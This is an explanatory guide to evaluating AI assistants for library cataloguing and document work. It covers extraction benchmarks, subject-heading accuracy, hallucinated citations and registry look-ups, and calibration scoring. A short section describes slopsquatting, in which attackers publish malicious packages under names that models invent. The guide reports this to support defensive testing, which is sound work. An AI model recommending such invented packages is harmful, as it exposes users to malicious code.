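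None of these scores suits a library, because a cataloguer would accept the rounded cost in a summary but would want the authors in their original order and the publisher's name in its approved form. The library therefore has to write its own rule for each field, and it can compare its results with a published score only if the rules are the same.

### Results on newer models

Models have improved quickly since these tests, and many systems now score above 95% on the older benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore built 100 deliberately difficult artificial documents for *ExtractBench Pro*, a November benchmark also from LlamaIndex. They ran trial systems on the drafts and made a document harder if too many systems got it right. As a result, the scores are much lower than the same models would get on ordinary paperwork.

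| System | Perfect documents | F1 over values | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 61% | 93.1% | 41 cents |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 96.3% | 95 cents |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus Max Effort | 56% | 92.7% | 37 cents |

Claude got two more documents entirely right, while GPT-6 Astra got more values right on average. This can happen because one missed detail can make many values in the same document wrong. In one document, a note explains that a later amendment replaces an earlier table, and an assistant that misses the note gets 308 of 3,986 values wrong. In a report on broadcast audiences, missing a single limit makes 21 of 35 values wrong. Claude's errors were mostly in documents like the broadcast report, where it had to add up figures under special conditions. It scored 60.9% on those, compared with 89.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

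A two-document difference is too small to rank the systems, especially as each had only one try per document. The settings also differed, with GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning level and Claude at medium. The time limit had a larger effect. Claude led with three hours per document, but with 30 minutes its share of perfect documents fell to 51%, while GPT-6 Astra's stayed at 59%. The 30-minute result would matter to an office with customers waiting, but not to one that processes documents overnight.

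This time, Zhang and colleagues told the coding agents to give the page and box for each value. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.2% for location, higher than any of the specialised extraction products. The documents differ from those in July, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but the coding agents' earlier zeros clearly came from the instructions. A library should ask for the location in the prompt, and score it along with the value, if it wants its cataloguers to be able to check each value.

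## Subject headings and other fields with no single right answer

Good cataloguers can choose different subject headings for the same report, so an assistant that disagrees with the existing record may still be right.

A subject heading is a standard phrase in a catalogue record that describes what a work is about. Anyone who searches for a heading should find all the library's books on that topic, whatever words their titles use. Cataloguers therefore take headings from a controlled vocabulary, a closed list of terms. They check each heading in an authority file, which lists each term's approved form and the variants it replaces. Most libraries in English-speaking countries use the Library of Congress Subject Headings, which date from 1898. *An Experiment with the Use of ChatGPT for LCSH Subject Assignment* (Chow, Kao and Li, 2024) puts the number of approved topical terms at 459,624.

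### How cataloguers build a heading

Many headings are strings of several parts. Chan (2026), in *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, gives the example "Architecture – Ontario – Toronto – History – 20th century" and divides the work of subject cataloguing into five steps. For a book about Toronto's buildings since 1900, they might go like this:

1. Work out what the book is about and suggest some terms, such as "Toronto buildings" and "architecture".
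2. Look up the suggestions in the authority file to find approved headings.
3. Choose the approved heading that fits best, here "Architecture".
4. Build the string. The *Subject Headings Manual*, a rule book of over 300 instruction sheets, sets out which subdivisions can follow which headings, and in what order.
5. Decide whether the string belongs in the record. *Better Recommendations* describes a rule that a topic should take up at least a fifth of the book to get a heading.

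An assistant can go wrong in three ways. It can suggest a term that sounds right but isn't in the authority file. It can combine approved terms against the rules, for example by putting "History" before "Ontario". Or it can build a valid string that doesn't suit the book, such as the Toronto heading for a book about Montreal. A checker can find the first error with the authority file and the second with the rule book, but must know the book's subject to find the third.

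### Early tests of chatbots

In *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, Dobreski and Hastings (2025) scored validity and correctness separately. In May 2024 they gave three free chatbots 50 exercises from a cataloguing textbook and graded the best heading in each response.

| Chatbot | Valid heading | Correct heading |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76% | 54% |
| Gemini | 48% | 26% |
| Copilot | 36% | 10% |

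The chatbots also made different kinds of errors. Of Copilot's 45 wrong answers, 26 were headings that don't exist, which an authority check would catch. ChatGPT's most common error was leaving out a subdivision, such as giving "Butterflies" for a book that needed "Butterflies – Nomenclature". "Butterflies" is an approved heading, so the same check wouldn't catch the error.

Grading only the best heading for each book overstates the chatbots' accuracy. ChatGPT suggested six headings per book on average, and 63% of its suggestions were valid, so a cataloguer who accepted them all would add about two invalid headings per record on average.

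An earlier experiment by Chow and colleagues is often cited for two figures, 90% and 23.3%. In January 2024 they gave GPT-3.5 the titles and summaries of 30 theses and asked for subject headings in MARC, the standard format for catalogue records. The field codes were right in 27 records (90%). In the other three, GPT-3.5 put headings for people or organisations in the field for topics.

The 23.3% is the share of records in which every heading was valid (7 of 30), not the share of headings that were valid. The model gave three to five headings per record. If it gave four each time and errors were independent, 70% valid headings would make 24% of records fully valid (0.7⁴). Dobreski and Hastings found that 63% of the same model's headings were valid, so the two studies probably agree quite well.

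Some of the invalid headings described their subject better than any heading in the approved vocabulary. GPT-3.5 suggested "Group counseling for men", but the approved list had group counselling only for children, teenagers and girls. A tester should still mark this heading as invalid, but record it separately from nonsensical ones, because the library can propose it as a new heading.

#### Books the model may have seen before

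A test on famous books may measure how well an assistant finds existing records rather than how well it catalogues. Holstrom's *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging* checked for this with ten well-known books, ten obscure ones, ten invented titles and ten full-text articles. Copilot's share of unapproved headings was 29% for the well-known books, 49% for the invented titles and 51% for the articles. ChatGPT's share stayed between 25% and 27% throughout.

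Copilot also exactly matched six of the Library of Congress's headings for *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*, including some long strings. Holstrom suspects that it looked them up. Copying a good record is useful if the library owns the same book, but it won't help with a new report from Eastmere. The test should therefore use documents that nobody has catalogued publicly.

### How much cataloguers agree

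The usual gold label for subjects is the existing catalogue record, which is one cataloguer's choice. *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library Catalogers* (Tonta, 1991) compared the headings the two libraries gave to the same 82 titles. Average agreement was 16% for exact matches and 36% when partial matches counted.

These figures use Hooper's measure, which divides the number of headings two cataloguers share by the number of different headings they use in total. If each chooses three headings and they share one, they use five different headings in total, so their agreement is 1/5, or 20%.

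Hooper's measure gives lower numbers than F1, the measure used in most AI tests. For a single book, with agreement *C*:

F1 = 2*C* / (1 + *C*)

An agreement of 16% corresponds to an F1 of about 28%. So if we scored the British Library's headings as an assistant's output against the Library of Congress's records, the average F1 per book would be at most about 28%. An assistant that scored 30% on such a test might be very good or very bad.

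Agreement between cataloguers varies with the vocabulary and the collection. The Library of Congress' *Exploring Computational Description Final Presentation* cites research in which cataloguers were in exact agreement only 30% to 50% of the time. *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* describes Cooper's 1969 argument that the indexers who agree most with each other don't necessarily do the best work. Two indexers can agree because they both choose the obvious broad term.

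### Better ways to score subjects

One option is to let the assistant suggest a ranked list and score the first *k* suggestions. Precision at *k* and recall at *k* are precision and recall calculated on those suggestions alone.

Suppose the Eastmere library has its own small vocabulary, and its record for a report has the headings "Flood control", "Public works" and "Local finance". The assistant suggests "Flood control", "Floods", "Public works", "Municipal engineering" and "Storms". Two of the five match, so precision at 5 is 40% (2/5) and recall at 5 is 67% (2/3). Precision for a list of five could be at most 60%, because the record has only three headings.

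Testers can also give partial credit. If the right heading is "Flood walls" and the assistant gives the broader "Flood control", the tester might award half a point. Medelyan and Witten, in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, proposed a measure of agreement that can take such relationships between terms into account. Partial credit is fairer than exact matching, but the tester has to choose how much to give, and an assistant could collect many half points by giving every book a vague heading. Vague headings are a fault in a catalogue because they leave the reader with hundreds of results to go through.

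In a Library of Congress prototype, cataloguers instead marked each suggestion as "Acceptable", "Too Broad", "Too Narrow" or "Wrong". Reporting those four counts avoids the argument about half points and lets the developers see what to fix.

Blind rating by specialists is the most informative method, but also the most expensive. The tester mixes the assistant's headings with those from the existing record, hides their sources, and asks specialists which ones suit the book. If they accept 90% of the cataloguer's headings and 80% of the assistant's, the library knows that the assistant's acceptance rate is ten percentage points lower than that of its current practice. An overlap score can't show this. The specialists should also list any important missing topics.

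### The Library of Congress experiments

The Library of Congress began testing automatic cataloguing of ebooks in 2022. The Library's interview with the two project leaders, *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024), explains the design. The team ran five open-source models on about 23,000 ebooks, mostly in English, and compared the results with the existing records field by field. A second phase added large language models and prototypes in which cataloguers reviewed suggestions. The team set a quality threshold of 95% F1, which only the Library's own control numbers reached.

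The tools did much worse on subjects than on most other fields. Annif, an indexing tool from the National Library of Finland that learns from past records, reached 35%, and the large language models had an F1 of 26%. One difficulty was the shortage of examples. The 23,000 books had about 26,000 different headings, only about 1,800 of which appeared three or more times. Genre was harder still, partly because most records had no genre terms to learn from.

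*Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, an August 2025 conference presentation, reports up to 99% accuracy for title and author but below 50% for subject and genre. It concludes that overall performance falls short of the 95% needed for full automation.

The 99% figure is a best case. The Library of Congress's *Exploring Computational Description* project page gives about 85% for author, title and identifiers, and the first-phase presentation gives 65% to 80% as typical for titles, names and publication details. The Library doesn't reconcile these figures, which cover different phases and models. "Up to" presumably refers to the best combination of model and field.

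A 95% threshold makes sense for titles, where the right answer is usually printed on the title page. For subjects, it is far above the rate at which cataloguers agree with each other, so an assistant could reach it only by copying the records. The closeness of the 26% to the 28% from Tonta's comparison doesn't show that the models were as good as cataloguers, because the books were different and a model's unmatched headings may be wrong or not exist, while a trained cataloguer's are mostly reasonable alternatives.

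In the Library's manual review of the first phase, cataloguers accepted some predictions that exact matching had marked incorrect, and they accepted a larger share of these for subject headings than for titles and names. The review covered the older models, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the large language models' headings were acceptable.

### LLMs4Subjects: catalogue matches and specialists' ratings

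*SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger comparison, called LLMs4Subjects, that used both kinds of scoring. Fourteen teams submitted results for English and German records from TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. Each system received a title and abstract and returned up to 50 ranked subjects from the GND, the authority file that German-speaking libraries share. The full version of the task had 204,739 possible subjects.

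The main ranking used recall against the catalogue, averaged over lists of 5 to 50 suggestions. TIB's subject specialists then marked each of the top 20 suggestions for 122 records as correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or incorrect. D'Souza and colleagues don't say whether the specialists knew which system had made each suggestion.

| Team | Rank by catalogue | Precision at 5, catalogue | Rank by specialists | Precision at 5, specialists |
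|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annif | 1 | 26% | 4 | 46% |
| DUTIR831 | 2 | 26% | 2 | 49% |
| RUC Team | 3 | 23% | 3 | 48% |
| DNB-AI | 4 | 25% | 1 | 53% |

The last column counts only suggestions marked as correct. If the irrelevant ones also count, DNB-AI's precision rises to 74%.

Precision roughly doubled when people judged the suggestions, as we would expect if the catalogue records leave out many reasonable subjects. Some of the increase could come from the choice of records, since the 122 were spread across 14 fields and weren't a random sample of the full test. Annif's recall at 5 fell from 49% to 30%, because the specialists added newly found correct subjects to the answer key, so there were more to find.

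The change in first place is partly due to list length. With five suggestions, Annif and DNB-AI had similar recall against the catalogue, at 49% and 47%. Annif's lead was larger on longer lists, but few cataloguers would read those to the end. The specialists looked at no more than 20 suggestions.

The teams' methods may also have mattered. Annif trained its classifiers on TIB's past records, so it could learn that library's habits as well as its subjects. DNB-AI prompted several language models for free keywords, matched each keyword to the nearest GND term, and used another model to rate the results for relevance. Apart from showing the models a few examples, it did no training on the records. Such a system is less likely to pick up one library's preferences, which would lower its score when its headings are compared with the catalogue but not when specialists rate them.

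D'Souza and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a searchable copy of the GND and told it to choose only from that vocabulary. It still ranked below the teams' systems, and some of its outputs contained badly formed GND codes.

### Why looking up headings isn't enough

Chan, a librarian at the University of Toronto, has connected Anthropic's Claude to the Library of Congress's live authority files. Claude can search for a term, read notes on how to use it, and see its approved form and variants. For the first six results of each subject search, the program also reports whether the heading can take a place name. This should prevent the common error of adding "Ontario" to a heading that doesn't allow it.

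In Chan's preliminary tests, look-up alone didn't produce headings that a cataloguer could defend at every step. The authority file lists "Architecture" and "History" as approved terms, but the rules for combining them are in the *Subject Headings Manual*. When Chan asked Claude to justify some of its strings, it cited no rule and said it had relied on its training. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the missing citation is a problem for a cataloguer who has to check the string.

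The Library publishes the manual only as PDFs, so Chan is converting it into files that separate background, procedures and reference lists. Claude will be able to search these files and must cite the instruction sheet behind each decision. A cataloguer can then check whether the sheet supports the decision, as with any other claim.

Chan's paper, published in August 2026, contains a plan for testing this but no results. The plan compares six set-ups:

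1. Claude with no outside help.
2. Claude with the authority files.
3. The authority files plus whole instruction sheets from the PDFs.
4. The authority files plus separate sections of the PDFs.
5. The authority files plus the converted manual.
6. The same as 5, with filters that narrow the search to the relevant type of rule.

Experts will help settle the correct answers in advance. Comparing the first two set-ups should show how much look-up helps, and later comparisons should show whether the rule book adds anything and whether the conversion is worth the work. A library could run the first three set-ups on its own documents without converting anything. It should count unapproved terms, broken rules and unsuitable headings separately, because look-up could remove nearly all the unapproved terms without reducing the number of unsuitable headings.

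## Hallucinated names: testing whether a named thing exists

Hallucinated names, such as Tomas Ellerwick in the Eastmere briefing, refer to nothing real. They may look like the names of people, published works, court cases, organisations, software packages or technical terms. Testers check these names in a registry, which is any database that shows whether a named thing exists, such as a library catalogue or a collection of court decisions. They have to interpret the results carefully because many hallucinated names are partly real and most registries are incomplete.

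### Invented, recombined and borrowed names

Most of the evidence concerns references to academic papers, because testers can check each part of a reference separately. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 faulty references from a leading AI conference. Their company, GPTZero, sells a tool for finding such references, but the list gives enough detail for readers to check each one. It includes the first three of these forms:

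- Everything is invented. One reference cites a 2024 article in the *Journal of Legal Technology*, and neither the article nor the journal exists.
- Real parts are wrongly combined. Another gives the title of DeepFM, a real paper on predicting clicks, with the authors, year and conference of a different real paper.
- A real identifier belongs to another work. A reference to an untraceable paper on financial trading has an arXiv number that leads to a different article. (arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before publication.)
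- The name has a real namesake. If the Eastmere briefing invents a surveyor called J. Patel, a search will find many people of that name, none of whom worked on the wall.

One reference on GPTZero's list shows how some parts can be right and others wrong.

| Part | What the reference gives | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Title | WebVoyager: Building an end-to-end web agent with large multimodal models | A real paper has this title |
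| Authors | John Doe and Jane Smith | Invented |
| Year | 2024 | Correct |
| Identifier | An arXiv number | It leads to a different article |

This reference would pass a title search and a check that its arXiv number leads to an article. Comparing the authors, or reading the title of the article at that number, would reveal the error. Testers should count such references separately from references to works that don't exist, because a reader can still find the WebVoyager paper.

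Other named things also have details to compare. A citation to a US court decision usually gives the parties, the court, the year, and the volume and page where the decision appears. A person has a role and an employer. A software package may have only its name, which makes it easy to look up but hard to distinguish from something else with the same name.

### The look-up, step by step

1. Extract every name from the output, and split references into title, authors, year and identifier.
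2. Normalise the names, so that differences in capitals, accents, punctuation and abbreviations don't prevent a match. For 40 journals and conferences, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, had to list 141 versions of the names.
3. Search a registry. If the assistant writes from supplied documents, search those first, since it should seldom name anything they don't mention.
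4. Compare the closest result with the name, and accept it if the similarity is above a set threshold.
5. Search a second registry with different coverage for anything that remains.
6. Have a person check the rest.

The fourth step involves a choice about how much each part should count. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scores references from 0 to 100:

score = 0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year

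A reference that scores 80 or more counts as confirmed. The WebVoyager reference gets 60 points for its title, none for its authors and 20 for its year, so it would just pass. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 60% of the weight to the title, 25% to the authors and 15% to the publication venue. With those weights, the same reference would score 75 if its venue matched, which the tool labels "partial".

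Neralla and colleagues ran their tool on the 100 references from GPTZero's list. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial, and passed 6. The titles were often close to real ones, but the listed author names revealed most of the fakes. Because every reference in the test was faulty, the result doesn't show how often the tool would flag a good one.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a set of documents contains 10,000 references, of which 50 are invented. A checker flags 48 of the invented references, but it also flags 149 of the 9,950 real ones (1.5%) because it fails to match them. Only 48 of its 197 flags (24%) are correct.

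The same checker looks much better on a test set with more fakes in it.

| Invented references in 10,000 | Caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 150 | 8% |
| 50 | 48 | 149 | 24% |
| 500 | 480 | 143 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 1,920 | 120 | 94% |

A second registry can greatly reduce false alarms. If it contains 80% of the 149 real references that were wrongly flagged and none of the invented ones, about 30 false alarms remain and 62% of the remaining flags are correct. A person then has 78 references to check instead of 197.

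*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from real papers. GPTZero's tool flagged 72% of the faulty references but also 47% of the correct ones, so only 20% of its flags were right. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, though it acknowledges a higher rate of false alarms. The paper's own checker caught 95% of the faulty references, and 75% of its flags were right.

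That 75% would not hold in ordinary documents, where faulty references are rarer than the 14% in the test set. The checker flagged 5.2% of the correct references. If 50 of 10,000 references were faulty, it would raise about 48 correct flags and 513 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. The test also counts a real paper with a wrong author or venue as faulty, so it measures more than whether a work exists.

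False-alarm rates can also change sharply from one set of references to another. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in an artificial test set by Shi and colleagues, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 correct references in the real-world set. The artificial set used clean records from bibliographic databases, while references in real papers contain abbreviations and leave out details.

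#### Gaps in the registries

A failed search is strong evidence only if the registry would almost certainly have listed the thing if it were real. DBLP, a database of computer science publications, matched 87% of the AI papers that Rao and Callison-Burch looked up, but only 9% of the quantum computing papers. All the papers were real, but the quantum ones had mostly appeared in physics journals, which DBLP doesn't focus on.

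Older, foreign-language and unpublished works cause the same problem. If a registry lacks 40% of the old council reports that Eastmere's briefings cite, and 5 in every 1,000 references are invented, then a search of 1,000 references will fail to find about 398 real reports and the 5 invented ones, so a report that isn't found has only about a 1% chance of being invented. The council's own archive would be a much better registry.

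### An audit that mistook its own errors for invented references

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The corrected version from that November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), put the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%.

The first audit had extracted the references from PDF files, and the extraction often lost spaces. When a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) ran into the text after it, the program looked up the whole string and found nothing. It classified 939 entries as "phantoms", but none was a fabricated reference. The second audit automatically matched 652 of them to real works. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably pieces of tables or captions. The program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and three of those contained nine of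 the 13 fabrications İlter later found.

The second audit took 9,281 references from the authors' original source files. İlter matched 8,645 of them automatically and reviewed 326 others with help from an AI assistant. The 13 fabricated references were among the 9,012 that İlter could check. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications, and two of those nine had the correct arXiv number of the work they distorted. Automatically comparing authors caught only two of the nine, partly because some titles had changed so much that a search did not find the real work.

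The first pass of the second audit labelled only five of the 13 fabrications as not found or as having another work's identifier. It labelled the other eight as partial matches, so reviewing only the failed searches would have missed them. İlter also recorded "not found" separately from "not checked", so that a database error couldn't count as evidence against a reference. However, no second person repeated the hand review, and 280 of its 326 verdicts involved no individual search.

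### Estimating how many references are invented

The largest audit avoids deciding whether each reference is real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories. They searched for titles in several steps:

1. They searched an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references.
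2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as web pages. This cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
4. They looked up what was left in Google Scholar, and accepted a title if they found a clear match or several papers that cited it.

Some real references still fail all four steps, so Zhao and colleagues used the unmatched rate from before 2023, when few authors had AI writing tools, as a baseline. They treated the rise above that baseline as invented references.

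Suppose 0.5% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 0.8% do now. In 100,000 current references, 800 are unmatched, of which about 500 are ordinary failures and 300 are probably invented. The method estimates how many references were invented but can't identify which ones, so an unmatched reference alone doesn't justify accusing the author who cited it.

| Repository | Main content | Invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
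|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing preprints | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science and law preprints | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four repositories gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their data end in August, so the estimate depends on the trends continuing to December. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August count, and they seem to have scaled up its number from a 10% sample of papers.

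The estimate depends on the baseline staying the same. If authors have started to cite more works that the databases don't cover, the unmatched rate would rise even if no citations were invented. The main evidence against this explanation is that rates were higher in fields, and in individual papers, whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Across fields on arXiv, the correlation was moderate (0.44).

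Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The method checks only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors. The Google Scholar step also accepts an invented work if several papers have already cited it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries, which exist only in other papers' reference lists, have increased steeply since 2024.

Peer review removed few of the suspect references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The share of invented works that remained may be lower, because authors had no reason to remove real works that were missing from the databases.

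### One biomedical paper in 277

News reports often say that one in 277 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in early 2026. The figure comes from *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers*, a letter that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the rate was one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025. The 2026 figure covers only the first seven weeks of the year.

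Practical Neurology gives the latest rate as about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The audit checked an average of 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of references were fabricated. That is far lower than the rate Zhao and colleagues found, and about a twentieth of the PubMed Central figure in the table.

Much of the gap probably arises because the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the main database of medical papers gives to each article. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that this excluded 23% of the references. An invented paper has an identifier only if someone attaches another paper's, so the excluded references probably included many of the fabrications. The two audits also define an invented reference differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

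CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the checker had 91% precision, so about one in eleven of its flags was wrong. The audit didn't estimate how many fabricated references the checker missed.

### Asking models for references directly

Rates are much higher in controlled tests. Naser asked ten models without web search for references on structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI, and they produced 69,557. GPT-5-mini hallucinated the smallest share of its references, 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest, 56.8%. When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses contained any.

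The published rates are probably too high. They count every reference with a score below 80 as hallucinated, including the study's "probable" matches, which score between 65 and 79. A language model with web search checked 75 probable matches and found that 71 were real. It also checked 75 references from the group classified as hallucinated and found that 8 were real. These checks may contain errors too.

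Naser also found that every model did worse when asked for recent references than for foundational ones. The overall rates were 74.1% for recent references and 55.0% for foundational ones. The direction of the difference is plausible because models have seen recent papers less often in training. But both rates are well above the 41.7% for all references combined, so they must cover only some of the references or contain an error.

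Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search an easier task, closer to cataloguing. They supplied a real paper's title and one or two of its authors, and asked for a complete reference in BibTeX, a standard format. Across 931 papers, the models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field.

Most of the errors were missing details, which made up 10.1% of all fields. Another 3.5% of fields were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% came from another work. Accuracy fell from 92.7% for well-known papers to 65.0% for recent ones, even though the models nearly always searched the web. Giving the models the official record and asking them to revise their first answer raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3%. An assistant that copies details from a registry therefore has fewer chances to make mistakes than one that writes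 them itself.

#### Why finished papers have lower rates

Tests like Naser's measure what a model produces when someone asks it for references and doesn't check them. Authors usually choose many of their references themselves, and some check the ones a model suggests. Many also use models with search, which Naser's test excluded.

A model can invent references at a much higher rate than the rate found in finished papers. If 2% of the references in a set of papers come unchecked from a model that invents 20% of the references it gives, only 0.4% of all the references are invented. That is close to the rate on arXiv, although the model is unreliable. A team can't use either rate to predict its own assistant's error rate unless the assistant works in similar conditions. The rate in finished papers also depends on how well people checked them.

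### Court filings and the question of blame

Courts have penalised lawyers for citing decisions that don't exist. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing one side in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after finding "inaccurate and fictitious" case citations and holdings in three filings. Checking a registry can reveal an invented case, but not an invented holding (what the court decided) attributed to a real case, as in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

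In October, a federal judge in New York ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found false AI-generated citations in that lawyer's filings. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge had already ended the case as a sanction.

A fictitious citation doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared papers from four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. They found no untraceable references in the 2021 papers, but 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. The timing suggests that AI is a major cause, but Bienz and colleagues note that they can't prove it for any single reference. Authors may have copied an invented reference from a database such as Google Scholar.

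People and ordinary software can also produce odd references. İlter found one that credited a magazine feature to "Jo, A.", probably because a program had mistaken the illustrator for the author. After GPTZero published its list, one research team said they had made a mistake in generating a reference and supplied the real work they had meant to cite. Testers should therefore report that a name is untraceable and leave the cause to a separate investigation.

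### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers install software packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. The next person who follows the model's advice will then install that code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

A study of 2024 models found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models invented 21.7%. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test on five newer models in April 2026, with 199,840 responses in all.

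| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Refusals or no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per response. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an empty response can't contain an invented package. DeepSeek, the only open model in the test, did about as well as the others, so the gap between open and commercial models seems to have closed.

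Churilov's earlier versions reported higher rates because they used registry lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. They also counted some correct code as wrong. Code can refer to a package by a different name from the one used to install it (PyYAML is "yaml" in code, for example), and the name used in code isn't always in the registry. The corrected version checked the live registries, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. It counted a name as absent only if two look-up methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

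About 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months. A tester who looked them up then would have wrongly passed them, so Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time of the response.

A registered name can also be dangerous. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed. Raj and Sahu (2026) found in *Names Can Hurt* that half the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A test for packages should therefore check who published the package and whether it is the one the task needs.

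Agreement between models is only a rough guide to whether a name is real. In Naser's test, 95.6% of the references that at least three models gave were real, so agreement is useful for deciding what to check first. But all five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker can reach users of several assistants by publishing one package under any of those names.

### Prompts about things that don't exist

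Users sometimes ask about a report, person or package that doesn't exist, perhaps because they have misremembered its name. An assistant can then treat it as real and add details. Raj and Sahu tested this with 300 programming prompts. Models invented packages in 0% to 10% of cases on routine tasks, but in 40% to 73% of cases on prompts designed to draw out a non-existent package.

A tester could ask the Eastmere assistant for a summary of the "2019 Eastmere Tidal Barrier Inquiry", which never took place. The assistant should reply that the documents mention no such inquiry, rather than invent a chair and recommendations. Before asking, the tester should search the council's archive for the inquiry, since a made-up title can match something real.

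The test also needs questions about real but obscure things. Otherwise, an assistant that denied the existence of everything would get full marks. With 50 false names and 50 real ones, such an assistant would score 50%.

The test report should list results from prompts with false names separately, because false names are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose an assistant invents details in 60% of responses to prompts with false names and in 2% of other responses. If one request in 50 contains a false name, the overall rate is 3.2% (0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 2%). Requests with false names would still account for over a third of responses with invented details, so improving how the assistant handles them may help more than lowering the 2% rate.

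## Stated confidence: does 90% sure mean right nine times in ten?

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the fields it marks 90% should be correct, and about six in ten of those it marks 60%. Separately, an assistant discriminates well if it gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A library can use calibrated confidence to predict how many errors a batch of records contains, and good discrimination helps it find them.

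Buyers will usually have to measure both themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None included a calibration score, though all included dozens of other results.

### Three measures on ten fields

Each measure needs two numbers per field: the stated confidence *p*, from 0 to 1, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the value is right and 0 if it is wrong.

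Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (fields in bin / all fields) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = Σ (*p* − *y*)² / number of fields

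The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures discrimination. The curve shows how many right and wrong answers lie above each possible confidence cut-off. The area under it equals a simple probability, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one)

For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

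Suppose two assistants each fill in ten fields and get eight right. Assistant A gives 80% confidence for every field. Assistant B gives 95% for the eight right fields and 20% for the two wrong ones.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Assistant B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1 |

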